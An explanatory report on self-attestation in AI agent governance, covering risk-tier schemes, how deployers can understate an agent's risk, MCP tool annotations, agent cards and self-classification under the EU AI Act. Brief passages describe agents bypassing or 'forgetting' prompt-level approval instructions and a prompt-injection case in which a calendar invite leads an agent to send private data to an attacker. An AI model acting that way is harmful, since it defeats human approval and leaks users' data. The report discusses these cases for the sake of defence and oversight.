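# Self-attestation as a basis for governing deployed AI agents

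## What self-attestation means for AI agents

Self-attestation is a formal statement by an organisation about its own system or conduct, which others rely on without first checking it. A company's tax return is one example. Many rules for AI agents start from such a statement. The organisation that deploys an agent fills in a form about what the agent does, and the answers determine which safeguards it must adopt. The organisation knows the most about the agent's job, but it also has to pay for any safeguards its answers trigger.

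### An agent that issues refunds

Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, says in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no agreed definition of an AI agent, though most agents plan and act over several steps with some independence. This report defines an AI agent as an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, for example to send messages, change records or make payments.

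When a customer tells an online clothing retailer that a coat arrived with a broken zip, the retailer's agent might read the message, look up the order, check the complaint against the returns policy, send a refund through the payment system and write a reply. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the mechanism as a loop in which a language model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the model uses the result to plan again. Under the report's definition, a program that only turned each message into one draft reply would not count as an agent. The report found in mid-2026 that answering customer queries was a typical job for companies' public-facing agents, usually under a set procedure and strict limits.

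The retailer is the deployer, which *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines as a body that uses an AI system under its own authority. A provider develops the system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A retailer that builds its own agent is both. Often another company supplies the general-purpose model on which the agent is built. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that the model and the agent are then regulated separately, each with its own duties.

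A control is a required safeguard. IMDA distinguishes access controls, guardrails and human approvals. For the refund agent, an access control might let it read orders but not card numbers, a guardrail might block a second refund on the same order, and an approval rule might send any refund above $200 to a clerk. Logging and outside testing are also controls. A tier is a risk class with a fixed set of controls. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) states explicitly that a tier applies to the deployment, not to the software. Two shops can therefore deploy the same refund agent in different tiers if one caps refunds at $20 and the other sets no cap.

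### From description to sanction

Governance by self-attestation runs through five steps.

1. Description: the retailer states what the agent does, which data and systems it can reach, and how far people supervise it.
2. Tier: the rules turn that description into a risk class, often through a scoring rubric.
3. Controls: the retailer adopts the safeguards that go with the tier.
4. Check: somebody compares the statements with the facts. This may happen before launch, years afterwards, or never. A spot audit is an unannounced or randomly assigned check of a sample.
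5. Sanction: a false statement that comes to light costs the retailer something, such as a fine, a lost contract or an order to switch the agent off.

In the last step, a contract or a statute has to supply the consequence. ISO/IEC 17000, the international standard on the subject, which Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces, notes that a statement of conformity does not in itself provide any contractual or legal guarantee.

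In one of IMDA's case studies, a single firm carries out most of the chain itself. It describes, classifies, controls and checks its own agent, and no outsider depends on its assessments. The firm, Dayos, is a Singapore-based automation company that built an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Before launch, Dayos scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles password resets and similar requests, 60% of the total, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the fault, and an engineer must approve the repair. It does not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. Every two weeks, a reviewer audits a sample of the cases the agent handled without an engineer.

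A self-assessment counts as self-attestation only if an outside party relies on it. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* asks security staff seven questions, including whether the agent keeps a clear record of its actions and whether anyone has tested it against malicious instructions. Google does not collect the answers, so a company gains nothing by making its agents look safer than they are. It would have an incentive to do so if an insurer or a regulator asked the same seven questions and acted on the answers.

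### Two kinds of claim

The retailer's form can contain two kinds of statement. "The agent only proposes refunds, and a clerk issues them" is a classification claim. It describes what the system is and does, which determines the rules that apply. "We log every refund" is a compliance claim, which states that the retailer has met one of those rules. Some statements are both. For example, human approval is a control in many schemes, and reporting it may also put the deployer in a lower tier.

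If a retailer falsely claims that its agent keeps a log, the duty to log still applies, and an auditor who asks for the log will discover that there is none. But if the retailer declares that the agent only proposes refunds when it actually issues them by itself, the agent drops to a lower tier and some duties no longer apply. An auditor using the lower tier's checklist may find every item in order and write a report that is accurate on each item but wrong about the agent. Describing a system as less risky or less autonomous than it is, known as understatement, does the same damage whether the retailer lied or made a mistake.

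A deployer that places its own agent in too low a risk tier can also avoid the check that would catch the error. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) proposes a voluntary scheme with three tiers. Its example measures include documentation and audit logs for the lowest tier and a kill switch and closer monitoring for the middle tier, while third-party validation appears only in the top tier. A deployer that wrongly places a top-tier agent in the middle tier therefore also avoids review by the outsider most likely to notice the mistake.

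Honest descriptions of the same agent can suggest different tiers. In the typical profiles that Liu and colleagues use to illustrate the scheme, "autonomous agents", which include customer service agents that resolve tickets independently, fall in the top tier. "Transaction agents", which execute payments and claims, fall in the middle. The refund agent fits both descriptions. Liu and colleagues tell users to assess the specific system rather than infer a tier from its type, so the label alone doesn't determine the tier, but the gap gives some idea of how much two defensible accounts of one agent can differ.

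A false compliance claim can still be worse than a false classification claim in a particular case. An agent that moves millions without the approval step its owner swore to is more dangerous than a misclassified refund agent with a $20 cap. In general, checking controls against a list exposes a false compliance claim, but somebody has to observe the agent at work to expose a false classification claim. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* requires observed behaviour to confirm the tier that an institution asserts. It treats an agent with no profile as a finding that calls for remediation, suspension or a documented decision to accept high risk. For the retailer, a payment record full of refunds issued at three in the morning, with no clerk on shift, would be enough to expose the false classification.

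Established practice offers limited help with classification claims. ISO/IEC 17000 defines attestation as a statement that someone has demonstrated the fulfilment of "specified requirements", which describes a compliance claim. A classification claim comes earlier, because it determines what those requirements are.

### Who does the checking

Conformity assessment is the practice of showing that a product, system or organisation meets requirements. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the standard terms, which depend on the checker's relation to the thing being checked. A supplier's declaration of conformity is the supplier's own statement that its product meets the requirements. Because the supplier makes the statement, it is a self-attestation even if the supplier paid an outside laboratory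 for the tests behind it. A certification is a statement by a body independent of both the supplier and the user.

Assessment by a customer falls between the two. The retailer might test a vendor's agent before buying it, or a fashion brand that pays the retailer to run its web shop might examine the agent that handles complaints from the brand's buyers. According to StandardsPortal, a website on standards and trade, customer testing is suitable where the buyer demands or allows it and somebody needs a factual basis for a decision. A customer has its own money at stake, but it will look mainly at harms to itself.

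A third-party auditor has no interest in the sale, but such bodies "do have a financial interest in the conformity assessment", according to a NIST presentation. The organisation under audit commonly picks and pays the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers the companies that develop the most advanced models, has an appendix on the risks of this "auditee pays" arrangement and the alternatives to it.

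Government inspection differs from auditing in its powers. In the EU, national market surveillance authorities check AI systems already on the market, and they can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). The retailer can dismiss an auditor it dislikes, but it cannot dismiss a market surveillance authority.

### The case for starting with the deployer

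Much of an agent's risk depends on how and where it is used, which its code doesn't show. IMDA's list of risk factors includes how much error the business can tolerate, whether anyone can reverse the agent's actions, and what sensitive data the agent can reach. The retailer already knows these facts. A refund to the wrong person may cost it $30, while the same software connected to supplier payments could lose far more in an afternoon. Reid and colleagues argue that the same failure can justify very different safeguards in two deployments, so they don't prescribe controls and leave the choice to the deploying organisation.

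Agents are also numerous, and they change. In the McKinsey survey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion reported scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Liu and colleagues call for a fresh assessment whenever an agent's capabilities, tools or setting change. If the retailer connects its refund agent to the loyalty-points database, it can update its description of the agent the same day. An inspector who visited once a year would have an outdated description for most of the year.

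Finally, public inspectors seem scarce, although the evidence is mixed. The EU's evaluation unit for frontier models had 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and it does not inspect deployers. National authorities do that, but Marcelin reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list of national contact points had eight entries for 27 member states. The law firm CMS, in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, counts a very high number of bodies with some responsibility, but that doesn't show how many people are able to examine an agent. In October, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, still reported criticism of the resources behind enforcement. However many inspectors there are, inspecting every refund agent in Europe in advance would be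 a poor use of their time.

### The case against relying on it

Under self-attestation, the firm that pays for an agent's controls also supplies the facts that determine them. In Liu and colleagues' scheme, moving up to the top tier can mean continuous monitoring, reports to regulators, outside validation and perhaps board approval. Liu and colleagues concede that scoring is subjective and that users will interpret the same rubric differently. Some firms may lie, but even honest ones will probably choose the answer that leads to cheaper controls more often than chance when two answers are both defensible. *Recursive Governance* (2026) would have the head of a business line score an agent's potential impact and the chief risk officer countersign, which helps somewhat, though both work for the firm.

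The deployer's superior knowledge also has limits. IMDA warns that an organisation using a vendor's agent may know little about how the agent operates or processes data. Even when the retailer can see everything, the form may contain the wrong questions. The retailer can truthfully state that a clerk approves every refund even if the clerk, after weeks of seeing the agent get nearly everything right, approves hundreds a day at a glance. IMDA calls this automation bias and recommends tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take to respond, neither of which a description of the approval step would show.

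The argument from change can also be made against self-attestation. Liu and colleagues admit that their framework assesses an agent at a single point in time and can miss drift over the agent's life. The retailer can update its description the day it adds the new database, but it has to notice that the change matters and then volunteer for what may be a more expensive tier, while leaving the description out of date requires no action.

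The shortage of inspectors is perhaps the weakest argument for self-attestation. If there are too few inspectors to examine agents before launch, there may also be too few to catch false descriptions afterwards, and penalties for those descriptions would then deter nobody. The shortage is a good reason to collect the deployer's account first, but it doesn't make that account more credible.

Regulators of ordinary products have long faced the same choice. Carnahan and Phelps observe that a supplier's declaration generally suits cases where the consequences of failure are low, where suitable penalties exist, or where there is a way to get bad products off the market. Their *Conformity Assessment Considerations for Federal Agencies* (2018) adds further questions for government agencies deciding how much independence to require, including whether the industry has a documented history of meeting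 its requirements and whether liability deters noncompliance. The refund agent does fairly well on some of these criteria, since its mistakes are small and the retailer can switch it off in minutes. AI agents as a class have almost no compliance history, so the evidence has to come largely from older fields. The first condition is also circular under a tiered scheme, because an agency that accepts declarations only for low-risk agents relies on those declarations to learn which agents are low-risk.

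## How a deployer's description sets an agent's controls

Schemes for governing AI agents use different rules to turn a deployer's answers into a tier, and the rule determines how much a deployer gains by understating the risk in an answer. Some schemes also require evidence for the answers, while others accept them without it.

### Twelve scores and a tier

ARC, the voluntary scheme that Liu and colleagues published in July 2026, is simple enough to work through by hand. The user picks one of seven agent types, such as coding assistant or transaction agent, and completes a checklist on whether the system counts as agentic. A system has "minimal agency" if it pursues a goal, receives information from its surroundings and can affect them. It is an "agentic system" if it also works in repeated cycles, adjusts to feedback and has a defined stopping point. The checklist result doesn't affect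 the tier, but Liu and colleagues include it because they think people who misjudge whether their system is agentic go on to make compliance mistakes.

The user then chooses one of five autonomy levels, which differ in the role left to a person:

- Level 1, operator: the person directs every action.
- Level 2, collaborator: the person and the agent plan and act together.
- Level 3, consultant: the agent leads and asks the person for expertise or preferences.
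- Level 4, approver: the person steps in only to approve specified risky actions.
- Level 5, observer: the person can only watch.

Finally, the user scores the agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions of risk, including what it may do, which systems it can reach and whether anyone can undo its actions. A single 3 or autonomy level 5 puts the agent in Tier 3, the highest. An agent with no 3 but at least one 2 goes into Tier 2. Tier 1 requires a 1 on every dimension, and autonomy level 3 or 4 can move a borderline agent to a higher tier.

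Liu and colleagues also calculate an average score, with a cut-off of 1.5 meant to separate low from medium risk. Under their rules, the average can never change the result, because an agent that scores 1 on everything averages exactly 1, and any agent with a 2 is already in Tier 2.

The rule that one high score is enough to raise an agent's tier matters much more. Liu and colleagues' typical decision support tool averages only 1.42, but it is in Tier 3 because it handles regulated data. To the objection that this will burden useful products, they reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. The rule also makes understatement harder, because a deployer that wants a lower tier has to understate every property that should score a 3.

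### Scoring the refund agent twice

Suppose the retailer's agent reads orders, checks the returns policy and pays customers through the retailer's own payment system. It sends refunds only to the original card and refers any refund above $200 to a clerk, which puts it at autonomy level 4. The table applies ARC's rubric to this agent, first with full answers and then with two of them slanted.

| Dimension | What earns a 3 | Full answers | Two answers shaded |
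|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | No real-time oversight | 2 | 2 |
| Decision scope | Enterprise-wide decisions | 1 | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Continuous autonomous feedback loops | 2 | 2 |
| Action authority | Full authority to execute transactions | 3 | **2** |
| System reach | Third-party or cross-domain systems | 2 | 2 |
| Blast radius | Enterprise-wide or public-facing harm | 3 | **1** |
| Persistence | Long-term memory | 2 | 2 |
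| Reversibility | Irreversible or cascading actions | 2 | 2 |
| Control authority | Command of a fleet of agents | 1 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Regulated or "crown-jewel" data | 2 | 2 |
| Aggregation risk | Inference across sessions | 1 | 1 |
| Data egress paths | Several tools or external routes | 2 | 2 |
| Average | | 1.92 | 1.67 |
| Tier | | 3 | 2 |

The retailer could slant both answers without writing anything plainly false. On action authority, it could say that the agent creates refund requests and the payment system executes them, which sounds like creating or modifying content, the rubric's middle score. On blast radius, it could point out that each mistake affects a single customer. That matches the rubric's wording for a 1, but the agent also deals with the public, which matches the wording for a 3.

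If the retailer answers fully, the controls Liu and colleagues list include third-party validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, and the retailer might need its board's approval before launch. If it shades the two answers, none of these apply, and the listed controls are limits on the agent's behaviour, a kill switch and enhanced monitoring. Shading only one answer would not help the retailer.

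Liu and colleagues' own example suggests that people can easily score an agent too low even when they have nothing to gain from it. They describe transaction agents as executing purchases and payments, yet their typical profile gives these agents a 1 for blast radius and a 1 for action authority, the score for read-only or advisory systems. The profiles are illustrative, and Liu and colleagues add that Tier 2 is arguably the lowest level for any transaction agent that deals with customers. But a 3 on either dimension would have moved the profile from Tier 2 to Tier 3.

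The form offers some protection. A stricter scorer might treat customers' names and addresses as regulated data, and this third score of 3 would keep the agent in the top tier despite the two understated answers. ARC also ends with a checklist of additional risk factors, including financial transaction processing. These factors can change the recommended controls but not the tier. A reviewer who saw the transaction box ticked beside a 2 for action authority would have good reason to question the score, but ARC doesn't require a reviewer.

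### A formula that counts declared tools

*Recursive Governance*, a July 2026 proposal for financial institutions, replaces the single decisive score with a weighted sum:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is the agent's potential impact, from 1 to 10, and A is its autonomy, from 1 to 5. T is a score for the tools the agent can use. A tool that only reads internal data adds 0.5 to T, and one that reads from an outside service adds 1. A tool that makes reversible changes adds 2.5, and one that makes irreversible changes, such as a wire transfer, adds 5. T is capped at 20, so the highest possible R is 38. Scores of 28.5 and above fall in Tier 1, the highest-risk tier, and scores below 15.2 fall in the lowest-risk tier. ARC numbers its tiers in the opposite order.

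Suppose the refund agent has an impact of 5 and an autonomy of 4, meaning it escalates exceptions and nobody reviews its routine actions. It has two internal lookup tools, a refund tool and a tool that sends replies. If the last two count as irreversible, T is 11 and R is 12 + 4.4 = 16.4, in the middle tier. If the retailer instead reports that somebody reviews the action logs every day, autonomy falls to 3 and R to 13.4, in the bottom tier. The retailer would then need to collect only 50 baseline samples of the agent's reasoning before launch, instead of 200. Checks for unauthorised changes to the agent's instructions would be weekly instead of daily.

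Autonomy has so much influence because the formula multiplies it by impact. Each step in autonomy adds 3 points for the refund agent and 6 points for an agent with maximum impact. Yet the proposal requires a countersignature only for the impact score and doesn't specify who assigns the autonomy score.

T includes every tool in the agent's declared toolset, whether or not the agent uses it. This is sensible before launch, when there is no use to measure, and an unused payment tool is still dangerous. The cap on T prevents a long list of harmless tools from inflating the score. One simulated agent in the paper has 60 read-only tools and scores 9.2, instead of the 32 that simple addition would give.

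A deployer that wants lighter controls may instead be tempted to declare too few tools. The paper proves that tools alone cannot lift an agent out of the bottom tier, but they can determine the tier of an agent near a cut-off. A simulated "capital reporter" scores 29.0, of which tools contribute 5.0. Omitting one tool with a weight of 2.5 would reduce the score to 28.0 and move the agent out of the top tier. For the refund agent, omitting the refund tool would reduce R to 14.4, again in the bottom tier.

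*Recursive Governance* makes it harder to leave a tool off the declared list than it would be on a paper form. Software reads the toolset from the agent's configuration files, and a tamper-evident log records each tool the agent calls. Comparing the log with the declared list would expose a missing tool once the agent had used it. No comparable record exists for the impact score. The paper's only test is a simulation of 17 invented agents with scores already assigned, so it doesn't show whether two banks would give the same agent the same score.

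### Evidence for the autonomy level

ARC takes its five autonomy levels from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025). Their paper, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, proposes a different way of assigning them, in which a third party, such as a government institute or a non-profit, issues "autonomy certificates". The developer would give this body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The body would then run its own private tests. If the agent passed, the certificate would set the highest level at which it may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. Adding a tool that can change a database, for example, would require a renewal.

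Feng and colleagues also sketch a test. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a person gives simple approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until the agent reaches that rate. The least involvement it needs to do so determines its level. This could take five rounds, although a tester could start at the level that seemed most likely. ARC adopts the levels without the certificates or the tests, so an agent is at level 4 in ARC if the user selects level 4.

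A certificate would still not reflect how the retailer's own clerk handles approvals, because the developer submits the agent for private testing, where that clerk isn't the approver. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that approvers may stop paying attention, but they leave open how to prevent this.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* is a working draft whose first author is a former acting head of the US regulator of national banks. It grades agents' autonomy from T0 (only reads or suggests) to T4 (acts without approval inside fixed limits). At T2 a person approves every material action, while at T3 the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain. A deployment counts as T2 only if its approval logs show that people take time over proposals and sometimes edit or reject them. If the logs show reflexive acceptance, the deployment is T3, even if the software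 requires a click to approve every action.

The draft also suggests that the institution test its reviewers by occasionally inserting a harmless but wrong proposal and blocking it before it takes effect. For the refund agent, this might be a refund on an order that never existed. The share of these proposals that clerks catch measures supervision far better than a deployer's statement that an approval step exists.

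A profile states which kinds of action the agent may and may not take, using twelve classes that range from reading data to creating other agents, with a separate class for moving funds. The retailer's claim that its agent merely "creates refund requests" would be hard to sustain, because an assessor can compare the declared classes with the agent's actual permissions. Every material entry also has a label showing whether it rests on a measurement, the configuration, a signed document, the owner's word, or nothing.

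Profiles have three levels of assurance. An institution compiles an "asserted" profile from its own documents and settings without running the agent. For a "validated" profile, the institution tests the agent, and for a "verified" profile, an independent assessor runs the tests. The overall level is the lowest achieved on any of four subjects: autonomy, operating context, permitted actions and controls. A profile whose autonomy is only asserted is therefore "asserted" overall, however strong the evidence about permitted actions.

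The draft acknowledges that institutions and vendors have "incentives toward favorable classification". One of its countermeasures is to treat claims without evidence as unprofiled, whereas under ARC an answer without evidence counts as much as any other. This has an effect only if somebody acts on the unprofiled status, because a bank willing to accept high risk in writing can carry on. The draft acknowledges that only pilots can show whether the countermeasures are sufficient. It doesn't prescribe controls for each tier. A profile records the controls the institution has chosen, and testing shows whether they exist.

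### Singapore's factors without a formula

IMDA's framework, updated to version 1.5 in mid-2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies, has no score or cut-off. Its factors for how severe a failure would be include error tolerance, sensitive data, reversibility, the agent's access to external systems and the range of actions it can take.

Five more factors affect how likely a failure is: the agent's autonomy, the complexity of its task, its exposure to outside systems, its reliance on an external provider and the complexity of the whole system. The deployer weighs these factors itself and decides how closely people should be involved. IMDA describes four arrangements, ranging from a person reviewing every action to a person only observing.

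The framework encourages deployers to reduce the risk as well as describe it. The retailer could remove the agent's access to systems it doesn't need, or have it follow a fixed procedure instead of its own judgement. In its case study of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA recommends enforcing human approval through system controls where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. This also makes the deployer's description of the approval step easier to check, because an outsider can inspect a software block more easily than they can confirm that an agent reliably follows an instruction.

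Without a cut-off, a deployer has no reason to lower a score slightly just to fall below it. But an outsider who thinks the retailer has underestimated its risk can only offer a different judgement, because there is no rule to cite. That is acceptable in voluntary guidance. A regulator that wanted to penalise misclassification under one of the laws that let organisations classify their own AI systems would need a clearer threshold.

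### Tool annotations

Software also relies on self-description, and can act on it within seconds. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI models to tools. A server offers the tools, and a client, the software that runs the agent, calls them. Whoever writes the server can attach annotations to each tool, including four yes-or-no hints. A March post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) explains what each hint means, what a client assumes if it is missing, and how the client might respond.

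| Hint | Meaning | Assumed if missing | What a client might do if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | No | Skip the confirmation step |
| Destructive | Its changes may destroy something | Yes | Show a warning first |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call is safe | No | Retry after a failure |
| Open-world | It deals with outside entities | Yes | Scrutinise the output |

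If the retailer's agent used a payment company's server, the read-only hint on the refund tool would be a small-scale classification claim. The payment company could remove the confirmation step before each refund by setting the hint to "yes".

In the Model Context Protocol specification, *Tools* (2026) requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers, and says a person should always be able to refuse a tool call. The protocol's developer documentation, *Class ToolAnnotations*, warns that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers. When contributors first discussed the hints, Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created the protocol, wondered what a client could do with information it couldn't trust. Another contributor, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The final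 specification leaves each client to decide how much weight to give them.

Vaughan (2026), in *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, decides whether a tool call needs approval. It checks the read-only hint first. If the tool is declared read-only, Codex may approve the call automatically without checking the other hints. Otherwise, a destructive tool always requires approval. One favourable answer can therefore be enough to lower the risk class, whereas under ARC one unfavourable answer is enough to raise the tier. Omitting the read-only hint does count against a tool, since the server's author must claim that the tool is read-only for it to get the lighter treatment.

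Model Context Protocol reports that many servers have no annotations, that clients differ in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults, and that most clients treat installation as the sign of trust. "Trusted" may therefore mean only that a user once installed the server.

Accurate annotations can still give a misleading picture of an agent, because each describes a single tool and some dangers come from a combination of tools. The March post cites the software developer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send information out. An agent with all three can read a malicious instruction in, say, a calendar invitation and send private data to the attacker. Five proposals for new or related annotations were open in March, and some would help a client notice such combinations. For a firm guarantee, the post recommends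 network controls or sandboxing, which confines a program to a closed environment.

### Agent cards

Agents also describe themselves to other agents. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification (Release Candidate v1.0)* defines an open standard for communication between independent and "potentially opaque" agent systems. Each agent publishes an agent card, a small file that another agent's software can read. Its main fields, listed in Google Cloud's *AgentCard*, include a name, a description of what the agent does, a version number and a set of skills. The card can also declare which permissions each skill requires, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026).

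A client uses the card to decide where to send work and which credentials to present. The documentation for AG2, an open-source framework for building agents, calls the card the client's "only source of truth" about a remote agent. An attacker who substituted a false card could redirect requests to another machine, remove a login requirement or advertise abilities the real agent lacks.

The protocol's defence is a digital signature. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the client converts the card to a standard form, fetches the signer's key and uses that key to check the signature. Signing is optional. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* notes that clients should verify any signature present and need a policy on which signers to accept.

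A valid signature shows who issued the card and that nobody has altered it since. If the retailer signed a card describing its refund agent as advisory, the signature would still be valid even though the agent kept issuing refunds.

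## AI rules that let organisations classify their own systems

ARC and *Recursive Governance* are only proposals, so a deployer can ignore them. Some laws and government directives also let organisations judge whether strict rules apply to their AI systems, and an organisation that judges wrongly can break the law. The best evidence of how organisations use this freedom comes from a New York City law on hiring software. The EU's AI Act will cover many more kinds of system, but its main duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027.

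### The exemption in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act applies some of its heaviest duties only to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are safety components of regulated products, and others because their intended purpose appears in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas that include employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. The list would cover an agent the retailer used to screen job applicants, but it doesn't cover the refund agent, however much money that agent pays out.

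Article 6(3) lets the provider of a listed system exempt it if it meets any one of four conditions. The examples below are adapted from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

| Condition | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" to the decision |
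| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed report | Replacing a person's decision with a substantially different one |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Finding inconsistencies in a teacher's grading | Inferring criteria from old decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| Preparatory task | Listing the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending how to decide that claim |

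A provider that meets one of the exemption's four conditions doesn't also have to show that its system is safe, so the European Commission wants all four read narrowly. No system that profiles people can use the exemption. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things such as people's health, reliability or performance at work. The rule probably excludes most agents that assess job applicants, since predicting how well someone will do a job is a form of profiling.

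Human supervision matters much less under the draft guidelines than in ARC or *Recursive Governance*, where reporting it lowers an agent's score. Under the guidelines, supervision counts only as evidence that the system's task is narrow, preparatory or limited to improving finished work. A provider can't escape the high-risk class just by requiring somebody to approve each output. A provider that wants lighter rules therefore gains much less from claiming that a clerk properly checks every decision, which is one of the hardest claims to verify.

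### Who decides, and what record remains

The provider classifies the system before putting it on the market or into service. A deployer does so only if it is also the provider, which it can become by changing the system's purpose. If the retailer bought a general office assistant and set it to rank job applicants, it would take on the provider's duties for that use.

Classification depends on the system's "intended purpose", which the provider defines in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A provider could therefore try to avoid the high-risk class by leaving hiring out of the description. The European Commission reads all the materials together, so a ban on using the product for hiring in the terms of service doesn't help if the provider's advertisements show it ranking candidates. A product marketed for general use counts as high-risk if its materials don't consistently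 exclude high-risk uses, particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. A provider that understates what its product is for can lose sales, because it has to tell customers the same thing it tells the authorities.

A provider that uses the exemption must write down its assessment before launch. The European Commission expects this document to explain the system's intended purpose, why it is on the Annex III list, which condition exempts it and why it doesn't profile people. National authorities can request the document at any time, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid those rules.

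The provider must also register the exempted system in an EU database. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, kept this duty but reduced the information required. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, describe registration as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. The regulation nevertheless deletes two items from the database entry: a short summary of the provider's grounds for the exemption and a list of the member states where the system is available. The entry still names the condition that the provider relies on, so an outsider will be able to see that a provider considers its hiring tool "preparatory" but won't see the provider's reasons.

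The draft guidelines encourage deployers to check the database of exempted systems before buying a system. The database includes only systems whose providers accept that Annex III covers them but claim an exemption. A provider that decides Annex III doesn't cover its system has no duty to document or register that decision. If a hiring product is missing from the database, its provider may have registered it as high-risk, decided that no registration was necessary, or ignored the law.

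### Agents with several parts

Without a further rule, a provider could split a high-risk agent into modules that each look harmless. For example, a recruitment agent might have one component that sorts applications by vacancy, another that copies qualifications into a table and a third that recommends whom to interview. The sorting component alone might qualify for an exemption as a narrow procedural task. The European Commission would assess the three as a single system because together they influence who gets an interview, so none of them could use the exemption. The draft explicitly extends this approach to agents that coordinate through linked actions.

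MCP's tool annotations, which describe one tool at a time, have no equivalent rule. Under the draft, a function can keep its exemption if it is genuinely separable and its output doesn't materially influence individual cases. The provider also makes that judgement, at least at first.

The draft isn't entirely clear about how far the rule goes. Paragraph 75 covers agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. Under paragraph 90, a system can't use the exemption if it is "part of complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", but the paragraph doesn't repeat the condition about purpose. On a literal reading, a harmless document sorter would lose its exemption as soon as somebody connected it to an agent. Paragraph 90 refers back to the earlier discussion, so the Commission probably intends the same condition to apply.

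The treatment of general-purpose products may affect more agents than either paragraph. Companies often sell an agent as a tool for almost any office task, and some of those tasks are on the Annex III list. To stay out of the high-risk class, the seller would have to clearly exclude those listed tasks in all its materials. A retailer that used the agent for hiring anyway would become the provider of a high-risk system. Under the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the original seller would not have to hand over its documentation if it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. The retailer would have to assess the agent, possibly without the seller's help.

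This interpretation is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 6 means. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026.

### Self-assessment after classification

A provider that accepts the high-risk label usually also checks its own compliance. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, systems in seven of the eight Annex III areas, including employment, education, credit and law enforcement, go through "internal control". The provider examines its own system and documents, and no outside body takes part. For biometric systems, such as software that identifies people by their faces, a provider can choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a national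 authority. AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure for the product.

A system that meets harmonised standards, which are official technical standards, is presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. The European standards bodies missed deadlines for these standards in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management for providers. A company that checks its own recruitment agent therefore still has few official standards to check it against.

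The delay is one reason the EU postponed the rules. For systems on the Annex III list, the classification rules and main duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. A system already on the market when its date arrives is exempt until its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Agents change often, so many will probably lose this exemption, but the company that changes an agent will be the first to judge whether the change is significant.

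The *Digital Omnibus on AI* also changes who checks some of these judgements. Where one company provides both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, the Commission's AI Office, rather than national authorities, supervises the provider, with some exceptions. Its officials can enter the provider's premises, examine records and order access to the system. They could use these powers to test a classification claim by watching what an agent does. A retailer that only deploys the agent remains under national supervision.

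### Governments that classify their own AI

Canada's Treasury Board issued the binding Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. It requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use an automated system for administrative decisions, such as whether to grant a permit. The department answers questions about the project, the decision, the data and the likely effects on people. Each answer carries points, and the raw impact score is the total as a percentage of the maximum.

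As of 2025, a score of up to 25% put a system in Level I, up to 50% in Level II, up to 75% in Level III and anything higher in Level IV. Higher levels bring heavier duties. At Levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement, while at Levels III and IV a person must make the final decision.

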